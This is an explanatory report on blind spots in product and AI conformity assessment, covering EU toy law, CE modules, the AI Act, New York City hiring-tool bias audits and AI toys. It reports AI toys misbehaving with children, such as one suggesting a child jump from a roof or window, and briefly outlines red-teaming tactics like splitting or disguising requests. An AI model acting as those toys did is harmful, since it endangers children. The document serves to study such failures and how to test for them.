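# Blind spots in conformity assessment and testing regimes for products and AI systems

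## How products and AI systems are tested and certified

Conformity assessment is the process of showing whether a product, process, service, system, person or body meets specified requirements, through testing, inspection, audit or certification. Governments use it to keep dangerous toys, lifts, medical devices and aircraft off the market, and in the past few years they have begun to build something similar for artificial intelligence. Some of its procedures have blind spots, which are classes of failure that a test cannot detect even when the assessor carries it out honestly and correctly.

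Most regimes follow the same sequence. A law states a requirement, usually in general words. A technical standard turns the requirement into measurable limits and describes a test method. An assessor applies the method to a specimen and decides whether it passes. If it does, the product receives a certificate or a mark and goes on sale. Public authorities and the maker continue to check it after that.

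### A toy bear in the EU system

A child could pull a plastic eye off a stuffed bear meant for children under three and choke on it. The EU's 2009 Toy Safety Directive, which a newer regulation replaces from August 2030, requires that toys for this age group, and any parts that come off them, be too large to swallow or inhale. Lawyers call this kind of rule an essential requirement. It binds the maker but contains no number that a laboratory could test against.

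The numbers come from a harmonised standard, which is a European technical standard written at the request of the European Commission. For toys, the main series is EN 71. In one of its tests, the tester clamps the bear's eye and pulls it for ten seconds with 90 newtons, about the weight of nine kilograms. If the eye comes off, the tester drops it into a small metal cylinder, 31.7 millimetres wide with a sloping floor, that represents a young child's throat. The toy fails if the eye fits entirely inside the cylinder.

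Makers do not have to follow the harmonised standard. The European Union's *Decision No 768/2008/EC* (2008), the template for the definitions and procedures in individual EU product laws, calls in its recitals for essential requirements precise enough that an assessor can apply them without a standard. But a product built to a harmonised standard gets a presumption of conformity, which means the law assumes it meets the requirements that the standard covers. Other makers have to show by other evidence that their products are safe. Most makers therefore follow the standard, so it matters a great deal whether one exists. European standards take about six years on average to write. In October 2026 the Commission proposed cutting this to four and accepting some intermediate drafts as a basis for showing conformity, according to Prompt Media's *Comisia Europeană propune reducerea de la șase la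 patru ani* (2026). Under some product laws, the Commission can also write a substitute, called a common specification, when the standards bodies fail to deliver a standard.

The Decision sets out eight basic assessment procedures, called modules A to H, and each product law lists the ones a manufacturer can use for a given product. Riskier products generally need more involvement from an outside assessor, usually a notified body, which is an organisation that an EU member state has designated to assess certain products before sale.

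| Module | What happens | Outside check |
|---|---|---|
| A | The maker tests the product, compiles the technical file and controls production | None (variants A1 and A2 add product checks) |
| B | A notified body examines the design, usually with a specimen; C, D, E or F must follow | Design stage |
| C | The maker ensures that production matches the type approved under B | None (variants C1 and C2 add product checks) |
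| D | A notified body audits the quality system for production and final testing | Production stage |
| E | A notified body audits the quality system for final inspection and testing only | Production stage |
| F | A notified body checks every unit, or a statistical sample, against the approved type | Production stage |
| G | A notified body examines each unit individually, typically for one-off products | Both stages |
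| H | A notified body audits the quality system for design, production and final testing | Both stages (variant H1 adds a design examination) |

The European Commission's *Introduction to Conformity Assessment and Conformity Assessment Procedures* (2009) goes through each module in detail for newcomers.

The maker can use two of these routes for the bear. If harmonised standards cover all the bear's hazards and the maker has followed them, module A is enough, and nobody outside the company has to examine the bear before it is sold. ProductIP's *Product Compliance Resources*, a compliance firm's summary of the Commission's guidance, calls this self-declaration. The maker still has to compile technical documentation, which the European Union requires to include an adequate analysis of the risks. If no suitable standard exists, or the maker has departed from it, the bear goes to a notified body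 for type examination under module B, and the maker then controls production under module C.

Notified bodies are often private testing companies, and the maker chooses one and pays its fees. Accreditation is the main control on their competence. Each member state has a single national accreditation body, which checks whether a laboratory or certifier has the staff, equipment and independence for the work it offers. Ashton (2026), in *European product act*, describes accreditation as public control rather than a commercial activity. The accreditation bodies also evaluate one another through a European network.

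At the end of either route, the maker signs an EU declaration of conformity and puts the CE mark on the bear. No authority awards the mark. A 1993 EU decision, since repealed, described it as a sign that the product meets the legally required level of protection and that the business has gone through all the required evaluation procedures, which is still a fair description. A four-digit number next to the mark identifies a notified body that took part in checking production. A bear that went through modules B and C has no number because the notified body was involved only at the design stage.

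### Self-certification and agency approval

The United States uses a looser version of module A for cars. Under a 1966 law, the manufacturer certifies that each car meets the federal safety standards and attaches a label recording the certification. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the federal regulator, does not approve cars before sale. It buys some cars from dealers, tests them, and can order a recall.

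Medicines and aircraft need approval from a government agency. A company cannot sell a new drug in the United States until the Food and Drug Administration has reviewed the trial data and approved the drug. For airliners, the Federal Aviation Administration issues one certificate for the design, another for the factory's production system and a third for each individual aircraft. In the EU, a national authority must approve each type of car before the manufacturer can sell it. Even in these systems, the company usually produces most of the test evidence, and the agency mainly reviews it.

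### What each kind of check looks at

Type testing means testing a specimen of a design and treating the result as valid for every unit made to that design. For a teddy bear, for example, the laboratory tests one bear, or a handful, as supplied by the maker. The result is then applied to the next hundred thousand bears on the assumption that the factory keeps using the same cloth, thread and eyes.

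A quality management system (QMS) is a company's documented procedures for designing, making, checking and correcting its products. An auditor reads the procedures, interviews staff and selects records to see whether people followed them. At a toy bear factory, for example, the auditor might check whether someone inspected a delivery of thread, or what happened after a customer complained about a loose eye. The auditor may never handle a finished bear.

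In market surveillance, authorities check products already on sale. Inspectors take units from shops, warehouses, ports and websites, ask for the technical file, and send some units to a laboratory. They reach only a small part of the market. According to Commission figures reported by Ashton, EU authorities checked 102 products per million inhabitants in 2024, up from 82 the year before. The 2024 rate equals roughly 46,000 products for the whole Union. Customs officers checked 82 of every million imports in 2024, down from 203 in 2022, because the number of parcels had grown so fast.

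Authorities can also target their checks at imports they think are especially likely to break the rules. From April to June 2025 they did this with toys and small electronic devices from four large online marketplaces. They found that 55% of the items broke the rules in some way, and that 84% of those tested in laboratories were dangerous. Because the checks were targeted, neither figure is an estimate for toys or electronics in general.

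Post-market monitoring means collecting data on how a product performs after it is sold. The maker usually collects it from complaints, returns, repairs and accident reports. The EU requires makers of medical devices to run a system for this and to report serious incidents to the authorities.

### The same parts in AI

Most links in this chain have a counterpart in AI testing, though the legal ones are weaker. The specimen is a particular version of a model, run with particular settings and tools. The assessor is usually the developer, and the verdict is often a judgement about whether the model has crossed a risk threshold that the developer wrote down in advance. No mark comparable to CE exists yet for large general-purpose models. Instead, developers tend to publish a report of their test results, often called a system card, when they release a model.

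A pre-deployment evaluation is any test of a model's abilities or behaviour before release. Many use benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a fixed scoring method. GPQA, for instance, has 448 multiple-choice questions written by experts in biology, physics and chemistry, and a model's score is the share it gets right. Other benchmarks test the model as an agent, for example by giving it a computer and faulty software to repair, then running a program to check whether the repair works.

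Red-teaming is a deliberate attempt to make a system fail, without a fixed list of questions. A tester checking whether a model will help someone make a weapon tries one approach after another, such as rewording the request, splitting it into harmless-looking pieces or hiding it inside a story, and records which attempts succeed. Because testers adapt as they go, the result depends a good deal on their skill and how long they have.

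Government institutes carry out evaluations of both kinds. The American one, part of the Commerce Department, began in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and later became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In May 2026 CAISI announced testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and said it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on models that were still unreleased. Developers often provide versions with the safeguards reduced or removed so that evaluators can measure what a model can do in areas such as biology or hacking, separately from what it would refuse to do for an ordinary user. The UK AI Security Institute does similar work, also by agreement with developers.

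Bias audits test AI systems that help make decisions about people. New York City has required them since 2023 for automated hiring tools. An employer who uses such a tool must have an independent audit no more than a year old and publish a summary of it. The auditor calculates a selection rate for each group by sex and by race or ethnicity, then divides it by the rate of the group selected most often to get an impact ratio. If a tool selects 40 of every 100 men and 30 of every 100 women, the impact ratio for women is 0.30 / 0.40 = 0.75. The city sets no minimum ratio, so tools do not pass or fail the audit.

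The EU's AI Act is the closest match to the toy bear's route. It brings "high-risk" AI systems into the product system, with technical files, declarations and CE marking. These include AI used as a safety component in regulated products and AI for listed uses such as hiring, education and law enforcement. Depending on the system, either the provider itself or a notified body carries out the assessment.

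### What is required and what is voluntary in December 2026

The high-risk rules do not apply yet. An amendment that came into force in July 2026 delayed them until 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, partly because standards were missing. The Commission asked for the standards in 2023, but the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. The European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026) reports that the first standard, on quality management systems, came out in October 2026 and the rest are still in development.

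The EU already requires some testing of the most powerful general-purpose AI models. Since August 2025, the AI Act has required providers of models that pose "systemic risk" to evaluate them and to carry out and document adversarial testing (in practice, red-teaming). The Commission has been able to enforce this since August 2026. No harmonised standard exists for these evaluations, and the Commission has not requested one. It points providers to a code of practice, but the European Parliamentary Research Service notes that following the code does not give them a presumption of conformity.

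In the United States, the binding rules for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models, come from the states. California's law took effect in January 2026, and New York's takes effect on 1 January 2027. National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* (2026) explains that New York will require developers to publish a transparency report when they release a new frontier model and to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, or 24 in some cases. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish and maintain a framework covering how they assess catastrophic risks and use third-party evaluation. Developers still choose which tests to run. Illinois's law, which also takes effect on 1 January 2027, goes further by requiring large developers to have an independent third party audit their compliance every year from 1 January 2028, as Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI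 Safety Law* (2026) explains.

Federal testing is voluntary. Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* counts all five major American frontier developers as participants in CAISI's evaluations, but the centre had no permanent legal footing when they signed up. It has since become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, and PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported in November that its staff were answering informally to a White House office. The White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing frontier models in August 2026 but had still not released it when CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) appeared.

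In September 2026 six companies (SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic) signed a one-page accord with the White House. They promised internal controls, an internal team to check that the controls work, an outside auditor or evaluator, and oversight by an independent board committee. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord names no common auditor or test method. In December the companies agreed to hire their auditors by the end of the month. They set no deadline for the auditors to finish their work, according to Stan (2026) in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

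## Telling a blind test from a missing rule or weak enforcement

A certified product can turn out to be dangerous because the test could not detect the fault, because no rule covered it, or because nobody ran the test properly. These causes need different fixes, so an investigator has to tell them apart before proposing a fix.

### What a pass is worth

A test's sensitivity to a class of failure, such as eyes that come off a toy bear, is the probability, *s*, that it gives a fail verdict when the failure is present. Its false alarm rate, *a*, is the probability of a fail verdict when the failure is absent. The test is blind to loose eyes when *s* and *a* are about equal, because the verdict then barely depends on whether the eyes are loose.

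Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, gives the effect of a pass:

odds of failure after a pass = odds before × (1 − *s*) / (1 − *a*)

The odds are the probability that the product has the failure divided by the probability that it does not. If *s* equals *a*, the fraction is 1 and the odds stay the same. The table applies this to 1,000 bears, assuming that 5% of them (50) have loose eyes.

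| Test | Faulty bears rejected | Sound bears rejected | Bears that pass | Faulty bears among them | Chance of loose eyes after a pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *s* = 90%, no false alarms | 45 | 0 | 955 | 5 | 0.5% |
| *s* = 20%, no false alarms | 10 | 0 | 990 | 40 | 4.0% |
| *s* = 0, no false alarms | 0 | 0 | 1,000 | 50 | 5.0% |
| *s* = 30%, *a* = 30% | 15 | 285 | 700 | 35 | 5.0% |

A high rejection rate is poor evidence that a test is sensitive. A test that rejects 30% of bears at random is as blind as one that passes everything, even though it looks strict and makers would certainly complain about it.

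Whether a test is blind depends on the failure in question. A pull test can be very good at finding a toy's loose eyes but blind to lead in the dye. A pass might still make lead slightly less likely, because a company that sews eyes on firmly may also buy its dye carefully. This indirect evidence is weaker when the risky component comes from another company, as the language model in a talking toy often does.

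### Five questions for sorting a case

An investigator can sort most cases by asking the questions below in order. Documents are usually enough to answer the early ones, but the fourth may require an experiment.

| Question | Answer that points to a fault | Diagnosis | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did a rule apply to this product and this harm? | No | Scope gap | Extend the rule |
| Did anyone carry out the required test? | No | Weak enforcement | Inspect more, and penalise |
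| Did the assessor carry it out honestly and correctly? | No | Weak enforcement | Check the assessors |
| Could a perfect run have caught the failure? | No | Blind spot | Change the test or add one |
| Did the rule-makers know about the risk and accept it? | Yes | Accepted risk | Publish the decision and review it |

Going through the whole list is worthwhile even after finding a fault, because a regime can have more than one. If nobody runs a test that would be useless anyway, an investigator who stops at the first problem will miss the second.

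The investigator can check whether the test, run perfectly, could have caught the failure by applying it exactly as written to a product known to have that failure and seeing whether the verdict changes. Sometimes reading the procedure is enough. But one escaped failure does not prove that a test is blind. In the table's first row, an honestly run test with 90% sensitivity still passes five faulty bears.

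The question about accepted risk matters because some tests allow certain risks on purpose. *Regulation (EU) 2025/2509 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025), the EU's new toy law, allows moving parts to present "the minimum risk inherent to their use". If a child pinches a finger in a toy that meets this requirement, the test may have worked as lawmakers intended. Critics can still argue that lawmakers set the limit in the wrong place.

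### Toys that a basic test would have stopped

In 2025 Toy Industries of Europe, the industry's trade body, bought toys from AliExpress, Amazon Marketplace, CDiscount, Fruugo, Joom, Shein and Temu, and sent 70 of them to an accredited laboratory. Its report *The online toy safety gap* (2025) states that 67 of the toys, or 96%, broke EU rules and that 86% had serious safety problems. The most common problem was small parts, which 26 toys either contained on arrival or released during testing. Seven toys had batteries that children could reach.

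This is a case of weak enforcement, because rules against small parts in toys for young children have existed since the 1970s. The trade body says basic laboratory tests would have found every fault. Many of the toys failed because of their design, so a laboratory would probably have seen the same problem in any specimen.

Some sellers did show certificates. One web page selling light-up "trick thumbs" with batteries a child could easily reach carried three certificates, two of them identical. The test reports appeared to be for a different product from a different factory. They also covered EN 71, the general toy standard, instead of EN 62115, the electrical standard the toy failed. Toy Industries of Europe did not investigate whether the documents were genuine, so it is unclear whether the sellers had forged them, borrowed them or mixed them up.

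The 96% can't be generalised to all toys, because the trade body, whose members compete with these sellers, bought only unbranded toys and unknown brands from sellers outside the EU. It also chose ten toys because they looked identical to ones that had failed in 2024, and all ten failed. Of the other 60, 57 (95%) broke the rules, so including those ten made little difference, but the choice of sellers may have made a lot. The diagnosis doesn't depend on the exact percentage, because the ordinary tests caught the faults as soon as somebody ran them.

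### Toys that talk

Suppose the bear now has a microphone, a speaker and a connection to a language model. The laboratory pulls on its eyes, checks whether its fur burns, analyses its dye and tries to get at its batteries, but nobody talks to it. Even if the laboratory does every test perfectly, the bear gets the same result whether it comforts a frightened child or suggests something dangerous.

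AI toys are an example of the second possibility, a missing rule. The American product safety regulator had issued no formal guidance on them when Mondaq's *Playtime With AI?* appeared in early 2026. According to that article, the U.S. PIRG Education Fund, a consumer group, tested four AI toys in 2025 and found that some would discuss sex or explain where to find dangerous objects at home. The New York State Senate's *Sen. Gounardes' Moratorium on AI Chatbot Toys Passes State Senate* (2026) describes a tester who told Miko, a popular AI robot, about jumping from a bunk bed and asked where else to jump from. Miko suggested a tree, a bench, the roof or a window, and added a reminder to be safe.

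Testers who set out to provoke an AI toy may get worse answers than children do in ordinary play. Emily Goodacre and Jenny Gibson, researchers at Cambridge, observed ordinary play by filming 14 children at London children's centres with Gabbo, a soft toy made by Curio Interactive. They then interviewed each child and a parent, using a drawing activity to help the conversation. They also surveyed early-years educators and ran focus groups and workshops with practitioners and 19 leaders of children's charities. *New Report Calls for AI Toy Safety Standards* (2026), published by CHIA, the Cambridge centre that Gibson co-directs, calls this the first systematic study of how AI toys influence development in children under five.

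The AI toy Gabbo often misheard children, ignored interruptions or mistook a parent's voice for the child's. According to the University of Cambridge's *Report calls for AI toy safety standards to protect young children*, when a five-year-old told Gabbo "I love you", the toy answered with a formal reminder to keep the conversation within its guidelines. When a three-year-old said "I'm sad", it misheard, called itself "a happy little bot" and changed the subject. Another three-year-old offered it an imaginary present, and it said it couldn't open the present. Children also hugged and kissed the toy. Most of the parents and educators thought such toys could help with communication skills, but many worried that children would form a one-sided attachment to them.

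The study covered fourteen children and one toy, so it can show that these failures happen, but not how often or whether they do lasting harm. The researchers kept it small so that they could observe play in detail, and Goodacre cautioned that the children's affection might simply reflect vivid imaginations. Still, a physical or chemical test cannot detect the kind of behaviour seen in these replies.

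The new EU toy law does little to change this. It mentions mental health only in its recitals, the explanatory paragraphs before the binding articles. One recital says makers should consider, "where appropriate", any risk that digitally connected toys pose to mental health. The article on the maker's safety assessment lists chemical, physical, mechanical, electrical, flammability, hygiene and radioactivity hazards. For toys that fall under the EU's AI, cybersecurity or radio equipment laws, it also requires the maker to take account of children's particular vulnerabilities. MediaLaws' *Talking Toys* points out that the recital gives no method for assessing mental health.

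The law still covers a talking bear. A binding article requires that toys present no risk to their users' health, which can reasonably include mental health, but no specific requirement or test backs up this general rule. The lawmakers knew about AI hazards and, rather than accept the risk, chose to leave them to the AI Act, whose classification rules determine which toys count as high-risk. If the assessment under that law doesn't examine the bear's conversations either, the blind spot remains.

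The route to a CE mark could favour less careful makers. A maker can assess its own toy only if standards cover the hazards it has identified. A company that lists conversation as a hazard will probably find no standard for it and have to go to a notified body, which has no agreed method either. A company that lists only the hazards named in the law may be able to declare the same toy safe by itself.

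If the same chatbot ran on a tablet, the problem would be a gap in the law's scope. The toy law excludes leisure software such as computer games, and MediaLaws concludes that a stand-alone chatbot for children falls outside it.

### Hiring audits in New York City

Local Law 144, New York City's bias audit law for hiring tools, has both weak enforcement and a blind test. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of the city's enforcement of the law from July 2023 to June 2025. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had reviewed 32 companies' published bias audits and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same set and found at least 17 potential violations, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC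 Promises Improvements*, explain that the potential violations concerned the quality of the audits, the auditors' independence, the data and methods, and whether employers had posted the results properly.

If all 17 are real and include the one that the city found, the city's review had a sensitivity of about 1 in 17, or 6%, which is nearly blind in practice. But the Comptroller's staff found the violations in the same companies' audits, so a more careful reviewer could have caught them, and the problem was weak enforcement. The department had not used its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office. Public complaints did not make up for the weak review either. The Comptroller's staff made test calls about hiring tools to the city's 311 hotline, and 75% of the calls never reached the department. One caller was told to complain to the employer.

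The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance. All 32 companies in the sample had published an audit, and the worst offenders may not have published one, so the sample cannot show whether non-compliance is widespread.

Better reviewers would not have fixed the audit's omissions. The impact ratios in the city's rule, reproduced in American Legal Publishing's *§ 5-301 Bias Audit*, cover sex and race or ethnicity. Guidance from DCWP, the city department, also lists combinations of the two. Age and disability are not included. *Null Compliance* (2024) uses the term "disparate impact audit" instead of "bias audit" because the calculation captures only one type of bias, a difference in outcomes between groups, and only for race and gender.

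In an invented example, a tool screens 1,000 applicants, half men and half women. In each half, 300 people are under 40 and 200 are older. The tool selects 50% of the younger applicants and 25% of the older ones, regardless of sex. It therefore selects 150 + 50 = 200 of the 500 men and the same number of women, so the impact ratio for women is a perfect 1.00. The ratio for older applicants is 0.25 / 0.50 = 0.50, but this disparity can go unseen because nobody has to calculate it.

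This audit has no pass mark, so a blind spot has to be defined in terms of the published figures instead of a verdict. The audit is blind to age discrimination because its figures can be identical whether or not such discrimination occurs.

Local Law 144 arguably has a scope gap too. It covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a human judgement. NYSSCPA's *New York City's Law for Disclosure of AI in Hiring Falls Short* (2024) quotes the co-founder of an auditing firm, who said many employers were arguing that their tools fell outside the definition because a human still had a say.

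### Why the remedies do not transfer

A stricter pull test would do nothing about the marketplace toys, because sellers who ignore a limit of 90 newtons will also ignore one of 120. The digital product passport in the new EU law is better suited to them. The maker must create one for each toy model, and customs systems will automatically check that it exists and that its product code matches before releasing the goods. This should stop toys that arrive with no papers, but probably not the trick thumbs, which had papers for something else. To catch those, somebody has to test the toy itself or check the certifiers directly, as American auditors did when they submitted fake products to the Energy Star programme.

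More inspections would not help with the talking bear either. If authorities examined ten times as many bears with the existing tests, they would get ten times as many passes and learn nothing about what the bears tell children. Somebody has to add a test of conversation. The first attempts show that this is feasible, although there is no agreed method or pass mark. Common Sense Media's *AI Risk Assessment* (2026) covered three AI toys in January and rated the overall risk "Unacceptable". The same group released tests of five more in November. Goodacre and Gibson want makers to try their toys with children and consult safeguarding specialists before release.

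Two American states have decided not to wait for a test. California's law, which the governor signed in September 2026, bans toys containing companion chatbots for children under 16 from January 2027 until January 2031. National Law Review's *California AI Toy Bill Brings Software Behavior Into Product Safety* (2026) notes that the law offers no route to compliance through testing or certification, so a toy with content filters and parental controls is still illegal. Mondaq's *California Enacts Five Children's Online Privacy Laws* (2026) describes a second law that, from 2029, introduces independent child-safety audits of chatbots aimed at children. This law closes a scope gap because it also covers chatbots on tablets. Whether the audits have blind spots will depend on what the auditors have to measure.

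New York's governor signed a five-year ban on AI chatbot toys on 24 November 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *New York Governor Kathy Hochul signs ban on AI chatbot toys* (2026). The ban starts on 22 February 2027 and covers toys for children aged 12 and under. When the state senate passed the bill in June, its sponsor described it as a pause while a task force of state agencies studied the risks. A ban doesn't require a test that can detect the risks, but it also removes toys that would have passed such a test. The Toy Association, the American trade group, opposes moratoriums and has written its own safety guidelines for AI toys, according to ConsumerAffairs' *New York bans AI chatbot toys for five years* (2026).

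New York City needs to fix both its enforcement and the calculations it requires, but it has promised only to improve enforcement. The department agreed to adopt ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part, including better handling of complaints and closer review of bias audits. It declined to look for violations proactively or to fully investigate those the Comptroller had found. The recommendations that Timko and Schmidt describe all concern complaints and enforcement. Even if the city adopted all of them, the tool that selects older applicants half as often could still get its 1.00, because only a change to the required calculations would expose the disparity.

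EU toy law requires part of this sorting. When a national authority restricts a dangerous toy because the maker has failed to fix it, the authority must report whether the toy fell short of the safety requirements or the harmonised standard was deficient. If the standard was deficient and the restriction is justified, the Commission must start the procedure for challenging the standard. Lawmakers had a practical reason to plan for this, because under the 2009 directive some toys had met every specific requirement and still put children at risk.

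### Whether a blind certificate is worse than no rule

Some critics would argue that a certificate from a blind test does more harm than having no rule, because people rely on it. This argument has some merit. The Council of the EU's *Toy safety* tells consumers that the CE mark ensures a high level of health and safety protection, although it lists only physical, chemical and biological hazards. When PIRG published its findings about what AI toys were saying, the Toy Association replied that all toys sold in the United States must meet mandatory standards and undergo rigorous testing, according to ConsumerAffairs' *AI toys found making disturbing comments to kids, report warns*. A parent could easily take that as reassurance about what the toys say.

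Certificates also have legal effects. EU countries may not restrict a toy that complies with the toy law, although they can act if it meets the specific requirements and still presents a risk. In Texas, courts presume that a maker is not liable if the product met a mandatory federal safety standard. But the standard must have covered the risk that caused the injury, and the injured person can rebut the presumption by showing that the standard was inadequate. These limits should stop a maker from using a choking test to defend what a toy says in conversation. They help parents less when they are shopping, because parents have no reason to know which risks the standard covers.

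The same regime does stop the failures it tests for. U.S. PIRG Education Fund's *Trouble in Toyland* (2025), the group's 40th annual report on dangerous toys, acknowledges that toys are much safer overall than they were decades ago. Testing is unlikely to be the whole reason, but scrapping the small-parts test because it doesn't cover what a toy says would bring back a potentially fatal choking hazard.

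Whether a blind test is worse than no rule depends on how much harm it prevents and how much harm misplaced trust adds. As a rough example, suppose that among 1,000 toys, 50 have loose parts and 50 say harmful things, and that every fault does one unit of harm. With no rule, the total harm is 100. A test that catches 90% of the loose parts but doesn't check speech reduces it to 5 + 50 = 55. The certificate would then be worse than no rule only if it made parents relax so much that the harm from each speech fault rose by more than 90%. If a speech fault is ten times as harmful as a loose part, a rise of just over 9% is enough. If the test catches nothing, any harm from misplaced trust makes the certificate worse than no rule.

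It is unclear how much parents relax because of a CE mark. For ordinary toys the certificate looks worth having, since choking can be fatal and the tests for small parts work. The critics have a stronger case where people would expect a test to cover much more than it does, based on its label. For example, a 55-year-old job applicant may think a "bias audit" checked for age bias when it didn't. Listing on the certificate the failures that the assessor looked for can fix this without giving up the test.

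## Matching each hazard to a test that could reveal it

The simplest way to find the failures that nobody looked for is to draw up a table with a row for each hazard and a column for each test. Each cell records whether the test could return a fail if the hazard were present. A row with no "yes" is a blind spot in the whole regime, even if every test works well on other hazards.

The table below matches each of the talking bear's hazards to checks that could reveal it. "Indirectly" means the check could find a cause of the hazard or a missing precaution, but not the hazard itself.

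| Hazard | Pull test | Dye analysis | Factory audit | Scripted conversations before sale | Complaints after sale |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The eyes come off | Yes | No | Indirectly | No | Yes |
| The dye contains lead | No | Yes | Indirectly | No | Unlikely |
| The factory switches to weaker thread after the laboratory test | No | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| The bear suggests a dangerous game | No | No | No | Yes | Yes |
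| A software update makes the bear's answers worse | No | No | No | No | Yes |
| The child grows attached to the bear and plays less with people | No | No | No | No | Unlikely |

Only complaints could reveal the bad software update, so a child would have to hear the bad answers first. Nothing in the table reliably detects unhealthy attachment. It develops slowly, and a parent who notices a change may not connect it with the toy.

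### Filling in the cells

A cell gets a "yes" only if the hazard is present in the specimen at the time of the test and changes something the test measures by enough to produce a fail. If a factory switches to weaker thread a month after the laboratory tested its bear, the pull test cannot reveal the problem, even though it measures the right property.

How finely to divide the rows is a matter of judgement, but a useful rule is to split a row whenever a test could catch one part of it and miss the other. For example, if the table has one row for "says harmful things" and a tester holds twenty short conversations with the bear in English, the cell gets a "yes", even though the bear might still give dangerous advice in Polish or after an hour of play.

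A "yes" to whether a test could reveal a hazard can mean anything from a slim chance of detection to near certainty, so it is better to record the test's sensitivity if someone has measured it. If two independent tests each catch 80% of toy bears with loose eyes, only 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of those bears pass both. But if both laboratories examine the same specimen, chosen by the maker, they will tend to miss the same faults, and the second test may add almost nothing.

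### Where the rows come from

Most rows come from hazard analysis, which engineers do in two directions. They can start from each component, ask how it might fail and work out what would follow, or they can start from an injury, such as choking, and work back to its possible causes. Both methods are good at finding ways a part could fail, but less good at finding harm from a product that works as intended, such as a toy bear that is very good at keeping a child's attention.

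Accident records, recall notices and court cases identify hazards that have already hurt someone, mostly in older products. Complaints arrive sooner, but they cover only harm that people can notice. A rejected 55-year-old job applicant, for example, cannot tell that a hiring tool selects older people half as often as younger ones.

Experts can fill some of these gaps, especially if they come from different fields and write their lists separately before they talk to one another. A child psychologist would probably think of attachment, which a mechanical engineer might miss. But experts can list a hazard and still analyze it wrongly. Boeing, for example, misjudged how quickly 737 MAX pilots would react.

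The method's main weakness is that it cannot show a missing test for a hazard nobody has thought of, because that hazard has no row in the table. If every row has a test, the tests may be good, or the list of hazards may just be incomplete.

Biologists estimate animal populations by catching animals twice, and a similar method gives a rough estimate of how many hazards are missing from a list. Two teams list hazards independently. If one finds 20, the other finds 15 and 12 are on both lists, the estimated total is 20 × 15 / 12 = 25. The teams have found 23 different hazards between them, so about two are missing. If only five were on both lists, the estimated total would be 60, and the teams would have found 30 of them. The formula assumes that the teams work independently and that all hazards are equally easy to think of. Neither assumption is quite true, and people with the same training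 tend to overlook the same things, so the real number of missing hazards is probably higher.

Open-ended observation can reveal hazards that nobody thought to list. Cambridge researchers filmed children playing with the AI toy Gabbo and saw it answer "I love you" with a reminder about guidelines, a response they did not have to predict. Red-teaming can do the same for AI models.

### The AI Act's assessment routes

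The EU AI Act is a good regime to try the method on because it requires very different checks for different high-risk systems. *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act* (Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues, 2026) already provides much of the information needed. It records which assessment procedures the Act and a dozen older product laws linked to it each allow for each category of product. Its four authors work for DAkkS, the German accreditation body, but write in their own names.

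Article 43 of the AI Act sets out the routes for conformity assessment. Under Annex VI (internal control), the provider checks its own quality management system (QMS) and technical documentation. Under Annex VII, a notified body audits the QMS, examines the technical documentation and returns for further audits. AI in products such as toys and lifts follows the older product law's procedure, usually built from modules A to H, with the AI Act's requirements added. The table shows what an outside assessor had to check under the Act as passed in 2024.

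| Route | Who uses it | Outside check of the AI system | Outside audit of the QMS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annex VI | Providers of AI for hiring, education, law enforcement and most other listed uses; biometrics providers can choose it if they fully apply harmonised standards or common specifications | No | No |
| Annex VII | Other biometrics providers | Yes | Yes, repeatedly |
| Modules B and C | Makers of some products containing AI | Yes | No |
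| Module H | Makers of some products containing AI | Yes | Yes, repeatedly |

One weakness Jacobs and colleagues found is that some routes, such as modules B and C combined, include no outside audit of the maker's quality management system.

### A system that gets worse after the test

The European Trade Union Confederation, writing in Social Europe, gives the example of a forklift truck that uses AI to detect people and brake. Suppose that when the notified body examines the truck, it fails to detect one of every 100 people who step in front of it. A year later the warehouse has new lighting and uniforms, and the truck fails to detect ten of every 100, but its certificate is still valid.

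Even a more careful examination that day would have missed this failure because the truck did not have it yet. A model that keeps learning can also change by itself. For instance, it can gradually become more biased when its outputs affect the data it learns from. The Act requires a new assessment after a "substantial modification", but changing a warehouse's lighting does not modify the truck.

A QMS audit helps because a QMS has to include post-market monitoring. The auditor can check whether the maker collects data from warehouses, whether anyone looks at it and what happened the last time the numbers fell. The table lists this as "indirectly" because the auditor finds out whether the maker would notice the problem, not whether the truck has it. Jacobs and colleagues conclude that assessors need to check both the organisation and the system, and to keep checking while the system is in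 use.

By that standard, Annex VI is the weakest route. The provider of a hiring tool assesses its own quality management system once, and no notified body later checks whether the provider follows its procedures. The law still requires the provider to monitor the tool after sale, but the assessment would not reveal a failure to do so.

### How older product law decides what counts as high-risk

Some AI systems in products go through none of these routes. Under Article 6 of the AI Act, AI in a product is high-risk only if it is a safety component of the product, or the product itself, and the older product law also requires a third party to assess that product. If the older law lets the maker assess the product alone, the AI Act's high-risk requirements do not apply, no matter how much danger the AI adds.

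Lawmakers wrote most of those older laws without AI in mind. A product that was fairly harmless with a simple switch may be much less predictable when a learned model controls it. The AI Act acknowledges in its recitals that product laws do not deal with risks specific to AI, but its classification rule still relies on those laws.

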